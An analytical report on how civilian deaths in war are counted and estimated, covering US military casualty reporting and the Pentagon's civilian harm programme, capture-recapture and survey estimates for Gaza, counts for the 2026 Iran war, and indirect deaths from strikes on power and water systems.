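But drone video can also mislead. On 1 April 2018, a US strike near El Burr hit a vehicle carrying a woman named Luul and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The crew did not notice the child, and AFRICOM announced the next day that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians, according to the Mail & Guardian. The command later acknowledged two civilian deaths, and its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* (2025) accepted a third after civil society organisations supplied new information. Classified records are sometimes better evidence than social media posts, but outsiders cannot check when that is true.

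The last reason is the definition of a civilian. AFRICOM doesn't count people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities as civilians. The law makes the same distinction, so the rule is sound, but applying it requires someone to decide whether each person killed had taken part. A monitor may list a man as a civilian because his family says he was one, while the military may list the same man as a fighter because of an intercepted call.

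Singh and Ali (2026), in *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, official says*, report that the Pentagon accepted that its operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three strikes in Yemen. In February 2026 it was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. For Latin America and the Caribbean, US Southern Command found no incident in 2025 in which its operations had probably caused civilian casualties. Yet US strikes on boats accused of carrying drugs killed more than 200 people between September 2025 and August 2026. Hardly anyone disputes the number of dead, because it comes from tolls published after each strike, but the administration calls the targets "narco-terrorists", while Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International consider the strikes unlawful killings.

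### When tracking changed practice

The best-documented case is Afghanistan. In 2008 the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition there, set up a cell to track the civilian casualties that its troops caused. General Stanley McChrystal took command the following year and made protecting the population a top priority (Garamone, *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*). He soon restricted air strikes on homes. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 552 civilians killed by air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. That is a fall of 69% in two years, even though the number of foreign troops more than doubled.

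Nobody can say how much of that fall was due to the cell, because the new limits on air strikes came at almost the same time. Tracking probably helped mostly indirectly, by showing commanders which situations led to deaths, such as soldiers firing on cars that approached a checkpoint too fast, and whether a new rule had helped. If McChrystal had not been willing to change the rules, the same figures might have gone unused.

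The African Union force in Somalia opened a similar cell in 2015 to track and analyse harm by its troops and help arrange payments to victims. There is much less evidence of its effect, and there seems to be no before-and-after count like Afghanistan's. The cell also depended on national contingents to report harm caused by their own soldiers, so it had less to analyse whenever a contingent chose not to report.

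### The Pentagon's plan and its reversal

The United States tried to make this kind of learning permanent. In August 2022 the Pentagon released an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan included new staff in each command, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them, and one database for the whole department. Under DoDI 3000.17, the database would hold reports from the public, data on the operations concerned, completed assessments and lessons, in standard formats where practicable. This would have let analysts compare cases across commands.

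The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The department had been closer in February 2025, when the inspectors judged seven objectives mostly complete and four partly complete, and the database was on track for first use that October.

Some of the problems predated the current administration. Fourteen parts of the department told the inspectors that they had struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, and some of its answers were vague, such as "combatant commands".

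The reversal began in February 2025, when the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the center or cutting it heavily. The Army secretary also recommended scrapping the action plan and DoDI 3000.17. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for the database, the steering committee stopped meeting, and one command had cut most of its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025, according to an official there.

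The inspectors concluded that the department may be failing to comply with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands also warned the inspectors that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and pulls staff away from other work.

The Pentagon disputed parts of the inspector general's review. Its policy chief said reviews of the center and the policy were under way, and he disagreed that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law. The Joint Staff said that one objective was complete by December 2024, that the department continued to meet its legal duties, and that it already shared lessons with the commands. The DoD Office of Inspector General left its recommendations open, replying that the Joint Staff had offered no additional evidence for its objections.

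For *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) obtained an unreleased Pentagon report on the center. The report shows that the center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and two defence officials told Turse in July 2026 that the number had not changed. Officials also said that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Wes Bryant, who led the center's work on harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, claimed that the Pentagon kept the center open mostly so that it could say it was following the law. The Pentagon's own staffing figures are more reliable than Bryant's view of its motives.

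The center was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments while it was losing staff. To match the output of the original 40, each of the nine people left would have to do about 4.4 times as much work. Software might help with the reading, for example by compiling maps, population data and past reports to describe the civilians around a possible target. But someone still has to check the result, and a fluent summary can make an old population figure look current.

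An AI assistant would help less with a disputed report of deaths. It could translate Somali posts and flag that two spellings may refer to one man or that two outlets had printed the same toll, but it could not replace interviews with the families in Jamaame if nobody has conducted them.

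## Estimating deaths across a whole population

Casualty recorders can list only the deaths that somebody reports. To estimate the rest, epidemiologists either compare several incomplete lists and use the overlap to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them, or interview a random sample of households and scale up the answers. Studies using each method in Gaza suggest that the territory's Health Ministry had recorded roughly 60% to 65% of violent deaths in the periods they covered.

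### Overlapping lists

Suppose a hospital lists 600 people killed in a city, a website that collects obituaries lists 500, and 300 people appear on both. The hospital caught 300 of the website's 500 names, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the deaths, its 600 names are 60% of the total, so 1,000 people died. As a formula:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the estimated number of deaths. Together the lists contain 800 different people, so the estimate implies that another 200 deaths are on neither list. The method is usually called capture–recapture because biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by catching, marking, releasing and recapturing animals.

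The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other, but in a war it often does. Suppose 1,000 people died, half of them near the hospital and half in outlying districts with no phone signal. The hospital lists 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, which makes 600 names. The website lists 80% and 20%, which makes 500. Both lists are as long as before, but now 390 people are on both, so the estimate falls to 769 (600 × 500 ÷ 390). The estimate is too low because both lists tend to include the same people, which makes them overlap more and seem more complete than they are.

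Researchers who know where each person died can apply the formula to each area separately. This gives the correct totals of 500 deaths near the hospital (450 × 400 ÷ 360) and 500 in the outlying districts (150 × 100 ÷ 30). However, researchers can adjust only for differences they know about.

The estimate can also come out too high if families don't report a death to the website once the hospital has registered it, because the overlap between the lists shrinks. Mistakes in matching names can distort the estimate too. In the first example, missing 30 of the 300 true matches would raise it from 1,000 to 1,111. The method leaves out anyone who had no chance of appearing on any list.

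A third list helps because it includes some people who are on neither of the other two. Researchers can check whether people on the third list are more likely to be on the second if they are also on the first, and then adjust for it. Ghodsi, Saadat and colleagues (2020), in *A three source capture–recapture study of fatal injuries in Iran*, did this in peacetime with records from the forensic service, the health department and the police in one county. They could not have tested whether the same pattern held among people missing from all three lists. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges that two of its three lists may not have been independent, because both drew on social media.

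### The overlapping-list estimate for Gaza

Zeina Jamaluddine of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and her colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in Gaza in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet*. One list came from hospitals, another from a Health Ministry online form where people could report deaths, and the third from obituaries on social media. According to Airwars' *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, the obituary list extended earlier work by Airwars, which had compared the names of victims it found online with official lists.

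Researchers estimated that traumatic injuries killed 64,260 people in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024 (95% confidence interval 55,298 to 78,525). The health ministry had reported 37,877 deaths. The journal's press release, published on Scimex as *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, wrongly describes the estimate as 41% higher than the ministry's count. The estimate is about 70% higher, and 41% is how far the count falls below it.

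The main criticism is that two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate isn't fully independent of the figures it was meant to check. It also depends on how the researchers modelled the links between the lists. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* that several plausible models together gave a range of 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. The bottom of that wider range is still about 25% above the ministry's count, so it is more certain that the ministry missed many deaths than how many it missed.

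### The Gaza Mortality Survey

Spagat and colleagues took the other approach. Their survey, published in February 2026, was the first to cover Gaza's whole population during the war, and it still seems to provide the latest estimate of violent deaths based on fieldwork. Ten teams from a Palestinian polling centre interviewed 2,000 households at 200 sites between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Only 58 of the 2,058 households they approached refused.

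A survey can estimate deaths without a list of the dead, but its sample must resemble the population. Fighting and Israeli restrictions kept the survey teams out of Northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they looked for families from those areas in the tents and shelters of the two governorates they could reach. The 2,000 households surveyed had 9,729 members on the eve of the war. Respondents reported that 393 of them had since died violently.

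The sample had too many men and too many small households, so the researchers gave people from over-represented groups less weight until the sample matched Gaza's pre-war population. This produced an estimate of 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025. Without the weighting, each person in the sample would have represented about 216 of Gaza's roughly 2.1 million people, and the 393 deaths in the sample would have implied about 85,000. The researchers separately estimated 8,540 excess deaths from disease and other non-violent causes.

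The 95% confidence interval is 63,600 to 86,800. It comes from the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another:

75,200 ± 1.96 × 5,920

If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the figure they would get by interviewing every household they could have sampled. If they had picked 9,729 people independently from all over Gaza, the standard error would have been about 4,000. The actual standard error is higher, partly because violent deaths cluster. One bomb can kill several people in a household and more next door, so the tenth interview at a site adds less information than the first.

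| Study | Method | Period | Estimated violent deaths (95% interval) | Ministry's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | Three overlapping lists | 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | 37,877 |
| Spagat and colleagues | Survey of 2,000 households | 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025 | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 49,090 |

### Memory, missing people and families with no survivors

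A confidence interval covers the luck of the draw. It doesn't cover mistakes in the answers or people whom the survey could never reach.

Respondents can forget deaths, misdate them or include relatives who lived elsewhere. In Gaza, interviewers first asked who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023 and then what had happened to each person, which made it harder to add a dead relative from another household. The wording of the question can greatly change the result. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* re-examines a survey of 1,976 households and finds about 200,000 violent deaths up to June 2011 if it counts every death reported within a household, but 140,000 if it counts only those with a death certificate. A separate question about respondents' siblings also gives 140,000.

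A household survey also misses families with no survivors. If one bomb kills all five members of a household and another kills one person in each of five households, ten people are dead, but the survivors can report only five. An aunt in another household may know about the first family, but she can't report their deaths because respondents report only deaths in their own household, to avoid double counting. Overlapping lists can include these deaths, since a hospital may have registered the bodies or a friend may have posted an obituary.

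Spagat and colleagues estimate that another 12,200 people were missing, most of them men, and count them all as alive. If all had died violently, violent deaths would total 87,400. Some may be in detention or out of contact, and others are under rubble. AhlulBayt News Agency's *Four Palestinians killed in Gaza in 24 hours* reports that rescuers recovered the remains of 129 people from 39 buildings where they had information that 233 were missing. The other 104 may have been elsewhere, or too little of their remains may have been left to find.

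About a fifth of the population had stayed in areas the teams couldn't enter. The researchers calculate that the estimate could rise by 7% to 27% if death rates were higher there.

The estimate could also be too high, because a single team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. The researchers found no difference between that team's supervised and unsupervised interviews. The team had worked in several heavily attacked areas, so leaving it out would bias the estimate downward, but it had also worked in three shelter sites that gave priority to families with casualties, which could bias the estimate upward. Without the team, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100, which is still entirely above the ministry's 49,090.

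### How reliable the ministry's count is

The Health Ministry is part of Gaza's Hamas-run government, and critics have accused it of inflating the toll for political reasons. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute and notes that recent studies have found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. The survey and the three-list study both suggest under-reporting. If their central estimates are right, the ministry's detection rate was 65% up to January 2025 and 59% up to June 2024.

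Médecins Sans Frontières (2025), the medical charity, ran a smaller check by surveying its own staff in Gaza and their families. Most of the violent deaths they reported were on the ministry's list, and none of the non-violent ones were. The absence of non-violent deaths matters because a ministry that wanted to inflate its list could have added them. However, the charity's staff don't represent all of Gaza, and health workers' families may be better than most at registering deaths.

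A senior Israeli officer told reporters in January 2026 that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, but the army later said the officer's statement didn't reflect official data, according to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*.

The ministry's count passed 73,000 in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *Palestinian death toll tops 73,000 despite ongoing Gaza truce* (2026), and reached 74,772 in late November, according to Yeni Safak's *At least 19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Gaza despite ceasefire*. Dividing the latest figure by 0.65, which gives about 115,000 deaths, would be unreliable because the ministry is slowly filling the gap that the survey measured. The count rose by roughly 1,700 between the two reports, while the number of people killed since the October 2025 ceasefire rose by only about 700. The other thousand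 or so must be earlier deaths that the ministry added late.

### Why civilian status is harder to establish

An investigator can use a body and an identity number to confirm a death, but establishing that the person was a civilian requires knowing what they did when they were alive, and the people who know may have reasons to hide it. Neither the ministry's total nor the survey separates fighters from civilians. The survey found that 56.2% of those killed violently were women, children or people over 64, but this is not the civilian share, because many men of working age are also civilians.

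Researchers sometimes infer the civilian share of deaths from the age and sex of the dead. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* applies this approach to five rounds of fighting in Gaza. Women and girls made up 43% of the 6,745 people on its list of deaths for the first 20 days of the 2023 war, compared with 22% in 2014, which suggests that the civilian share was much larger in 2023.

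The survey's figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind. The survey estimates that 32,900 men and 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 died violently. If civilian men had died at the same rate as women, the 16,300 additional men killed would be fighters, and about 78% of all the dead would be civilians. The assumption is doubtful because men may have gone out more often to find food or dig for survivors, in which case some of those additional men were civilians. But fighters who died in tunnels may be among the missing.

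The best-known figure, 83%, uses Israeli data. The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead by that May. The Health Ministry had then counted about 53,000 deaths:

1 − 8,900 ÷ 53,000 = 0.83

The military did not dispute the database when +972 and Local Call first asked about it. It later told The Guardian that the figures in the article were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it did not say which figures were wrong or supply others.

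That response is too vague to refute the reporting, but the calculation does have a weakness. It counts all the dead as civilians unless Israeli intelligence had named them as dead fighters, so it miscounts fighters whose bodies nobody identified and men who took up arms without joining either group. If the 53,000 dead included another 4,000 such people, the civilian share would be 76%. Israeli officials had publicly claimed that their forces had killed as many as 20,000 fighters, which would make the share 62%. Including civilians whom the ministry missed would raise it. The 83% is best read as the share of the recorded dead whom Israeli intelligence had not identified by name as fighters. It is strong evidence that most of the dead were civilians, but weaker evidence for the exact share.

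### Counts for the 2026 Iran war

No survey or overlapping-list estimate seems to exist yet for the Iran war, so the available figures are counts of reported deaths. Most cover the 40 days from 28 February to the ceasefire of 8 April 2026.

HRANA, a US-based group that documents human rights abuses in Iran, records at least 3,636 deaths in *Between Missiles and Repression* and describes its figures as documented minimums. The Norway-based group Hengaw gives a total more than twice as high in *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). Iranian state bodies have published several totals. Iran Human Rights cites one from the Foundation of Martyrs, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reports the forensic service's count in June.

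| Source | Killed | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRANA | At least 3,636 | 1,701 | 1,221, with 714 more unclassified |
| Hengaw | At least 7,650 | 1,030 | At least 6,620 |
| Foundation of Martyrs, April | 3,468 | 45%, or about 1,560 | Not given |
| Forensic service, June | 3,519 | Not given | Not given |

HRANA and the Iranian state are opponents that agree on a total of about 3,500 deaths, but their totals could be close because both leave out the same soldiers. HRANA believes that many more soldiers died than it could confirm, because the government hides military information, according to NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*. If HRANA is right about civilians and Hengaw is right about the military, civilians were about 20% of the dead. The share is 47% to 66% in HRANA's own figures, depending on how many of the unclassified dead were civilians.

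The number of civilians killed is therefore more certain than their share of the dead. HRANA's minimum of 1,701 is probably the best figure for the 40 days, because the group builds it from individual incidents and keeps doubtful cases separate. Official civilian figures are a little lower. *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign Were Civilians*, an Antiwar.com article, quotes one of 1,460, which is 42% of the official total, not 45%. The United Nations' *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists more than 2,100 civilians killed by 30 March, which exceeds HRANA's count from eight days later. The UN figure may include some people whom HRANA left unclassified.

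The method based on age and sex is a poor guide here because strikes on factories or government offices can kill mostly men even if all the dead are civilians. The forensic service's count in April included 496 women and girls among 3,375 dead, according to Rediff's *Over 3,300 people have died in Iran in this war* (2026). Doubling the 496 to allow for an equal number of civilian men and boys gives about 990 civilian deaths, close to Hengaw's figure.

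Later official statements are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. On 22 November, the head of the Foundation of Martyrs said that 7,200 people, including 623 children, had died in the 40-day war and the 12-day war of June 2025 together, according to Tehran Times' *623 children martyred in US-Israeli wars on Iran over past 18 months*. Iran had put the toll of the 2025 war at about 1,060 soon after it ended. If that figure still stands, about 6,100 people died in 2026, far above the official counts from the spring and much closer to Hengaw's. This is only an inference, because he did not give separate totals for the two wars. On 20 November, another official had said that at least 428 children died in the same two wars, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *At least 428 children martyred in two wars against Iran, official says*.

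Counts that stop in April also miss later deaths. *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) cites Iran's health minister as saying that US strikes on the night of 1 September killed 18 people. The Iranian Red Crescent said four people had died at a wedding.

### From a total to a single strike

Francesco Checchi, one of Jamaluddine's co-authors, told the NZ Herald that deaths from injuries matter partly because they bear on "whether the campaign is proportional". The legal test of proportionality, however, applies to each attack separately, and neither method of estimation can isolate the deaths from a single attack. A very high total is still a reason to examine how a force chooses its targets.

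The Gaza survey did not ask where people had died. It also reached only about one household in 190, so a strike that killed people in five households had less than a 3% chance of affecting any household in the sample. Interviewers can ask who was responsible, as they did in Iraq, where respondents named a party for about four in five violent household deaths, according to *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*. But the household survey recorded only 72 violent deaths in eight years of war, too few to divide reliably among several armed groups, let alone thousands of operations.

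A different limitation of the overlapping-list method is that nobody can match the unlisted deaths it estimates to a strike. In the first example, the figure of 200 people missing from both lists comes from subtracting one number from another, so it includes no names, dates or addresses.

Even counts built from incidents may not cover the same ones. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) gives at least 1,443 civilian deaths up to 23 March, a figure from HRANA's parent organisation, and at least 130 incidents, which Airwars identified itself. Many of the deaths may have happened in incidents outside the 130, so dividing one figure by the other to get about 11 deaths per incident would be meaningless.

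Comparing death tolls from before and after a force adopts a new targeting system would not solve this problem. With two surveys as precise as the one in Gaza, the toll would have to change by more than about 22% before researchers could rule out sampling error at the usual 95% level. Even a larger fall could be due only to the force dropping fewer bombs. To link any of the deaths to the system, researchers would need to know which strike killed each person and whether planners had used the system for that strike. They could learn the second only from the military's own logs.

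## Harm from the loss of power, water and health care

If a strike on an electrical substation stops water pumps, people in distant districts may fall ill and die weeks later. To connect those deaths to the strike, researchers have to trace the damage through the power and water networks, then estimate how many people would have died without it.

### From the substation to the sickbed

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a list of measurements for tracing this kind of harm. They cover physical damage, the changes in services that may result, and the changes in people's well-being that may follow. After the substation strike, for example, burnt transformers might lead to dry taps, and then to illness and death.

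| Link | What UNIDIR suggests measuring | Why the harm may stop or shrink there |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Share of power stations, substations and lines destroyed or only partly working | The grid may route power around the gap |
| Electricity | Hours of power a day | Pumps and hospitals may have generators |
| Water | Share of homes that regularly get safe water; share of people with less than 50 litres a day | Families may boil water or find a clean well |
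| Hospitals | Share of health facilities with interrupted water | Other hospitals may take the patients |
| Disease | Share of people with water-related diseases; number of outbreaks | Prompt treatment saves most patients |
| Death | Death rate from unsafe water and poor sanitation | Some of these people would have died anyway |

The number of damaged substations is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. A network with spare capacity can lose a substation without anyone losing water, while one that was already failing may have left many homes without water before the attack. UNIDIR recommends recording how many households a service reached before the attack, as well as how many plants have stopped working. Analysts also have to check staffing and supplies, because an undamaged treatment plant can't supply safe water if its engineers have fled or it has run out of chlorine.

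Hospitals can suffer twice. They may lose their own power and water just as people who drank from the river begin to arrive.

UNIDIR suggests repeating the measurements in widening circles around the explosion, at 10 metres, 100 metres, 1,000 metres and so on, and again after a week, a month and a year. It acknowledges that harm doesn't really spread in circles. A house 200 metres from the substation may draw water from an unaffected main while a suburb ten kilometres away loses its supply, so tracing the pipes would often be more useful than measuring distance.

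### Excess deaths among the water users

UNIDIR cites UNICEF, the UN children's agency, as saying that children in conflict zones are nearly 20 times more likely to die of diarrhoeal disease than from the violence itself. But diarrhoea also kills children in poor countries at peace, so the war didn't cause all of those deaths. Epidemiologists subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

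If the 100,000 people who depend on the pumping station normally die at a rate of 0.15 per 10,000 a day, researchers would expect 135 deaths over 90 days (100,000 × 90 × 0.15 ÷ 10,000). If the rate rises to 0.20 after the strike, 180 people die, an excess of 45. That is more than the 40 registered residents of the apartment block, but nobody can tell which 45 of the 180 would otherwise have lived.

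A survey would probably miss the increase. Among 3,000 of these people, researchers would expect about four deaths at the old rate and about five at the new one. Even if the strike had killed nobody, about 38% of such surveys would find five or more deaths by chance. Researchers would have to survey about 57,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 95% confidence level, even if they knew the old rate exactly. A complete register of deaths could detect the increase, but registration often breaks down in a war.

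The result also depends heavily on the expected rate. If the true rate without the strike was 0.17, the excess is 27, and if it was 0.13, the excess is 63. Small errors in the expected rate have a large effect because the excess is a small difference between two larger numbers.

One remedy is to compare the affected district with a similar one that kept its water, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the death rate in the second district rose from 0.15 to 0.17 over the same 90 days because food prices went up everywhere. The strike would then explain only 0.03 of the 0.05 rise in the affected district, or 27 deaths instead of 45. The method assumes that the two districts would have followed the same trend without the strike. It also assumes that the strike did not affect the second district, which may be wrong if displaced families moved there or its hospital took in the first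 district's patients. In that case, the comparison would understate the harm.

### Iraq after the 1991 bombing

The US-led air campaign of January and February 1991 badly damaged Iraq's electricity and water systems. The Los Angeles Times' *170,000 Iraqi Children Face Death, Health Study Finds* describes a Harvard team's report on the consequences. The team wrote that without electricity, "water cannot be purified, sewage cannot be treated" and hospitals could not cure treatable illness. It expected deaths and disease to increase, and said these increases were "all linked" to the destruction of the power system.

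The mechanism is convincing, but the figure of 170,000 was a forecast. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) reports a measured infant mortality rate of 80.0 deaths per 1,000 live births from January to August 1991, compared with 22.7 in the same months of 1990. That is 3.5 times the 1990 rate, but 4.1 times the 1989 rate and 2.7 times the 1988 rate. CESR attributed the rise to a combination of causes, including dirty water and shortages of food and medicine.

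The UN had imposed economic sanctions in August 1990 on Iraq, which imported about 70% of its food, and uprisings in the north and south followed the war. Because the sanctions and uprisings could also have led to child deaths, even a perfect count of those deaths in 1991 could not have shown how many came from the loss of electricity.

Researchers also disagreed about the number of excess deaths among children under five. *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*, by the demographer Tim Dyson (2006), reviews the main estimates and adds a new one.

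| Source of the estimate | Period | Excess child deaths |
|---|---|---|
| International Study Team's household survey, 1991 | January–August 1991 | About 46,900 |
| Analysis of a UNICEF survey, 1999 | 1991–98 | 380,000–480,000 |
| Working group for the UN's oil-for-food inquiry, 2005 | 1991–96 | 45,000–68,000 |
| Dyson, 2006 | 1991–2003 | 670,000–880,000 |

*Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) reports that the first survey covered 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households. The survey's estimate for eight months is higher than the working group's lower figure for six years. The UNICEF-based estimate is five or six times the working group's per year.

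The estimates differ partly because they assume different expected death rates. The lower UNICEF-based figure assumes child mortality would have stayed at its late-1980s level, while the higher one assumes it would have kept falling as it had since about 1960. Both figures use the same survey, so this assumption alone accounts for the difference of 100,000 deaths between them.

The larger dispute was about whether the survey data were genuine. UNICEF had run its 1999 survey with the Iraqi government, which wanted the sanctions lifted. The working group relied more on a 1997 census, which suggested that child mortality had risen by only about 10%. It also raised the possibility that the government had tampered with the UNICEF data. In 2006, Dyson thought the group's reading of the census was probably flawed and that child mortality had "almost certainly" risen sharply in 1991 and stayed high.

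He later changed his mind, concluding in a 2017 paper with Valeria Cetorelli that surveys after the 2003 invasion showed no large and lasting rise in child mortality, and that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 survey. The estimates of several hundred thousand deaths therefore look unreliable. The 1991 survey was separate, and a sharp but brief rise that year could still have happened. For more than a decade, though, anyone compiling data on the effects of bombing a power grid could have cited serious research for either tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of child deaths in Iraq.

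### Cholera in Kosti in 2025

On 16 February 2025, a projectile hit a power plant that supplied Kosti, a city in Sudan's White Nile State, and people fell ill within days. MSF's *Sudan* (2025) cites reports that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, had fired it. Sudan War Monitor's *Attack on power plant causes wave of cholera in Kosti* confirmed damage at the plant but couldn't verify what had started a fire there.

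The city's water pumps stopped, and people turned to untreated river water and water from donkey carts. By 20 February, health officials had detected more than 400 cholera cases, which they blamed on the water shortage, according to The New Arab's *Over 400 cholera cases reported in southern Sudan city* (2025). Cholera symptoms usually appear between a few hours and five days after infection, so the timing is consistent with that explanation. The treatment centre at Kosti's main hospital went on to admit more than 2,700 patients, 92 of whom died.

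That is about 3.4% of the patients, whereas prompt treatment normally keeps the figure below 1%. The hospital ran out of space and staff treated some people on the floor, so some patients may have died for lack of care. However, most patients were already severely dehydrated when they arrived, which would also have raised the death rate.

The 92 deaths cannot all be attributed to the strike. Sudan had declared a cholera outbreak in August 2024 and had recorded more than 55,000 cases in 12 of its 18 states by late February. UNICEF's *Cholera surges in Sudan's White Nile State* (2025) also cites falling vaccination rates and crowded camps in a state that hosted about 650,000 displaced people and 400,000 refugees. Cholera might have spread in Kosti that spring even with the pumps running, though probably more slowly.

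The count for Kosti is easy to confuse with UNICEF's count for the whole state. UNICEF also reported 2,700 cases, along with at least 65 deaths, but its count began on 1 January, more than six weeks before the attack. A researcher who attributed all of those cases to the strike would include people who fell ill before it.

To handle this uncertainty, UNIDIR suggests sorting outcomes by the strength of the causal link. Its strictest category, "demonstrable causality", requires explosive weapons to be the sole cause. The loss of tap water in Kosti might qualify. The cholera deaths fit better under "reasonable association", where a link is plausible but other causes may have contributed. Sorting outcomes this way shows uncertainty that a single total would hide, but it doesn't give the number of people who would have lived without the attacks.

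### How network models forecast an outage

Planners could try to forecast such harm before an attack with a network model, which represents the power grid as points joined by lines. The points are power stations, substations and users such as pumping stations, and each line can carry only so much power. To simulate the loss of a substation, the software removes that point and recalculates how power flows through the rest. It then disconnects any overloaded line and recalculates, repeating this until the flows settle or the grid fails.

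Suppose two substations each supply 50 megawatts to a city and can each carry 80. If one fails, the other can't carry the full 100, so engineers have to cut off at least 20 megawatts of demand. If they cut off a factory, the water pumps keep running, but if they cut off the district that contains the pumping station, the taps may go dry. An analyst can't predict from the flow equations which they will choose.

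The next part of the model describes how other services depend on electricity. If the pumping station has three days of generator fuel and its tanks hold another day's water, the taps run dry four days after the power fails. Nobody goes without water if engineers restore power on the third day, but people go without for six days if repairs take ten. A forecast of the repair time that is wrong by a few days can therefore miss a serious shortage.

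AI could speed up these calculations or estimate quantities that engineers don't know. In *Deciding under algorithms*, a guest post on the ICRC's blog, the legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon uses the example of a substation. A decision-support system could simulate several outages, identify the affected areas and estimate the effects on hospitals and the water supply. Power companies already use similar tools to study cascading failures, but she notes that there is little public documentation of how armed forces use them.

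The evidence for such models is strongest at the start of the chain, where power companies can compare calculated flows with readings from their own grids and test a model against past blackouts. Forecasts of repair times have much weaker support in a war, because crews may come under fire or run out of parts, and the enemy may strike again. An attacker also lacks much of what the company knows, such as which pumps have working generators. No published test seems to compare a force's forecasts of lost civilian services with what happened after a series of strikes, and Geairon offers none. She warns that the available data often omit improvised repairs and the informal ways people get aid, so a precise-looking forecast may miss serious harm.

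Even a good forecast of the outage leaves several steps before a forecast of deaths. For the substation, a planner might estimate that:

- 60% of the 100,000 people lose piped water
- half of those drink unsafe water
- 3% of those who drink it fall seriously ill
- 5% of those who fall seriously ill die

Multiplying these gives 45 deaths. The real figure is about nine if all four percentages are too high by a factor of 1.5, and about 228 if all four are too low by the same factor. The errors would often partly cancel out, but a planner who sees only "45" cannot tell how wide the range is.

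### Why learned models struggle

A developer might try to skip these steps by training a model on past attacks, with the number of indirect deaths as the label. There are very few independent cases to learn from. A hundred strikes on one country's grid in one winter share the same repair crews, weather and health system, so they teach a model much less than a hundred strikes in different wars would. Statisticians approximate the loss as follows:

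effective number of cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of strikes, *m* is the number of strikes in each war, and *r* measures how similar the outcomes are within a war, from 0 to 1. With 100 strikes spread evenly over five wars and an *r* of 0.5, the developer has the equivalent of about 9.5 independent cases (100 ÷ 10.5).

Several strikes may also contribute to the same harm. MSF's *El Obeid drone attacks* (2026) reports at least 141 drone attacks in Sudan's North Kordofan state between the start of 2026 and 8 July, most of them on the city of El Obeid. The attacks damaged the city's main power station, water points and fuel stations. About 100,000 displaced people were sheltering in the city, and some camp residents had just over a litre of water a day, compared with the 50 litres in UNIDIR's list. Cholera had also spread into the state from a neighbouring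 one. A developer would have to decide which attack caused the water shortage. A grid might survive four strikes and fail at the fifth because the first four used up its spare capacity. Blaming only the fifth would teach the model that the first four were harmless, but dividing the blame equally would be arbitrary.

When harm takes a long time to appear, labels recorded early are too low. If the 45 excess deaths occur evenly over 90 days, a developer who records the outcome after two weeks will count only seven. Waiting a year would catch more of the deaths, but by then many other things would have affected the death rate.

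Repairs and relief also complicate the label. In Kosti, UNICEF supplied fuel and chemicals to the main water treatment plant, which secured safe water for about 150,000 people. Within a week of the attack, health workers began a campaign to vaccinate more than a million people. These measures presumably saved lives, so the death toll reflects both the strike and the response. A model trained on that toll would underestimate the harm from a similar strike on a city that aid workers couldn't reach.

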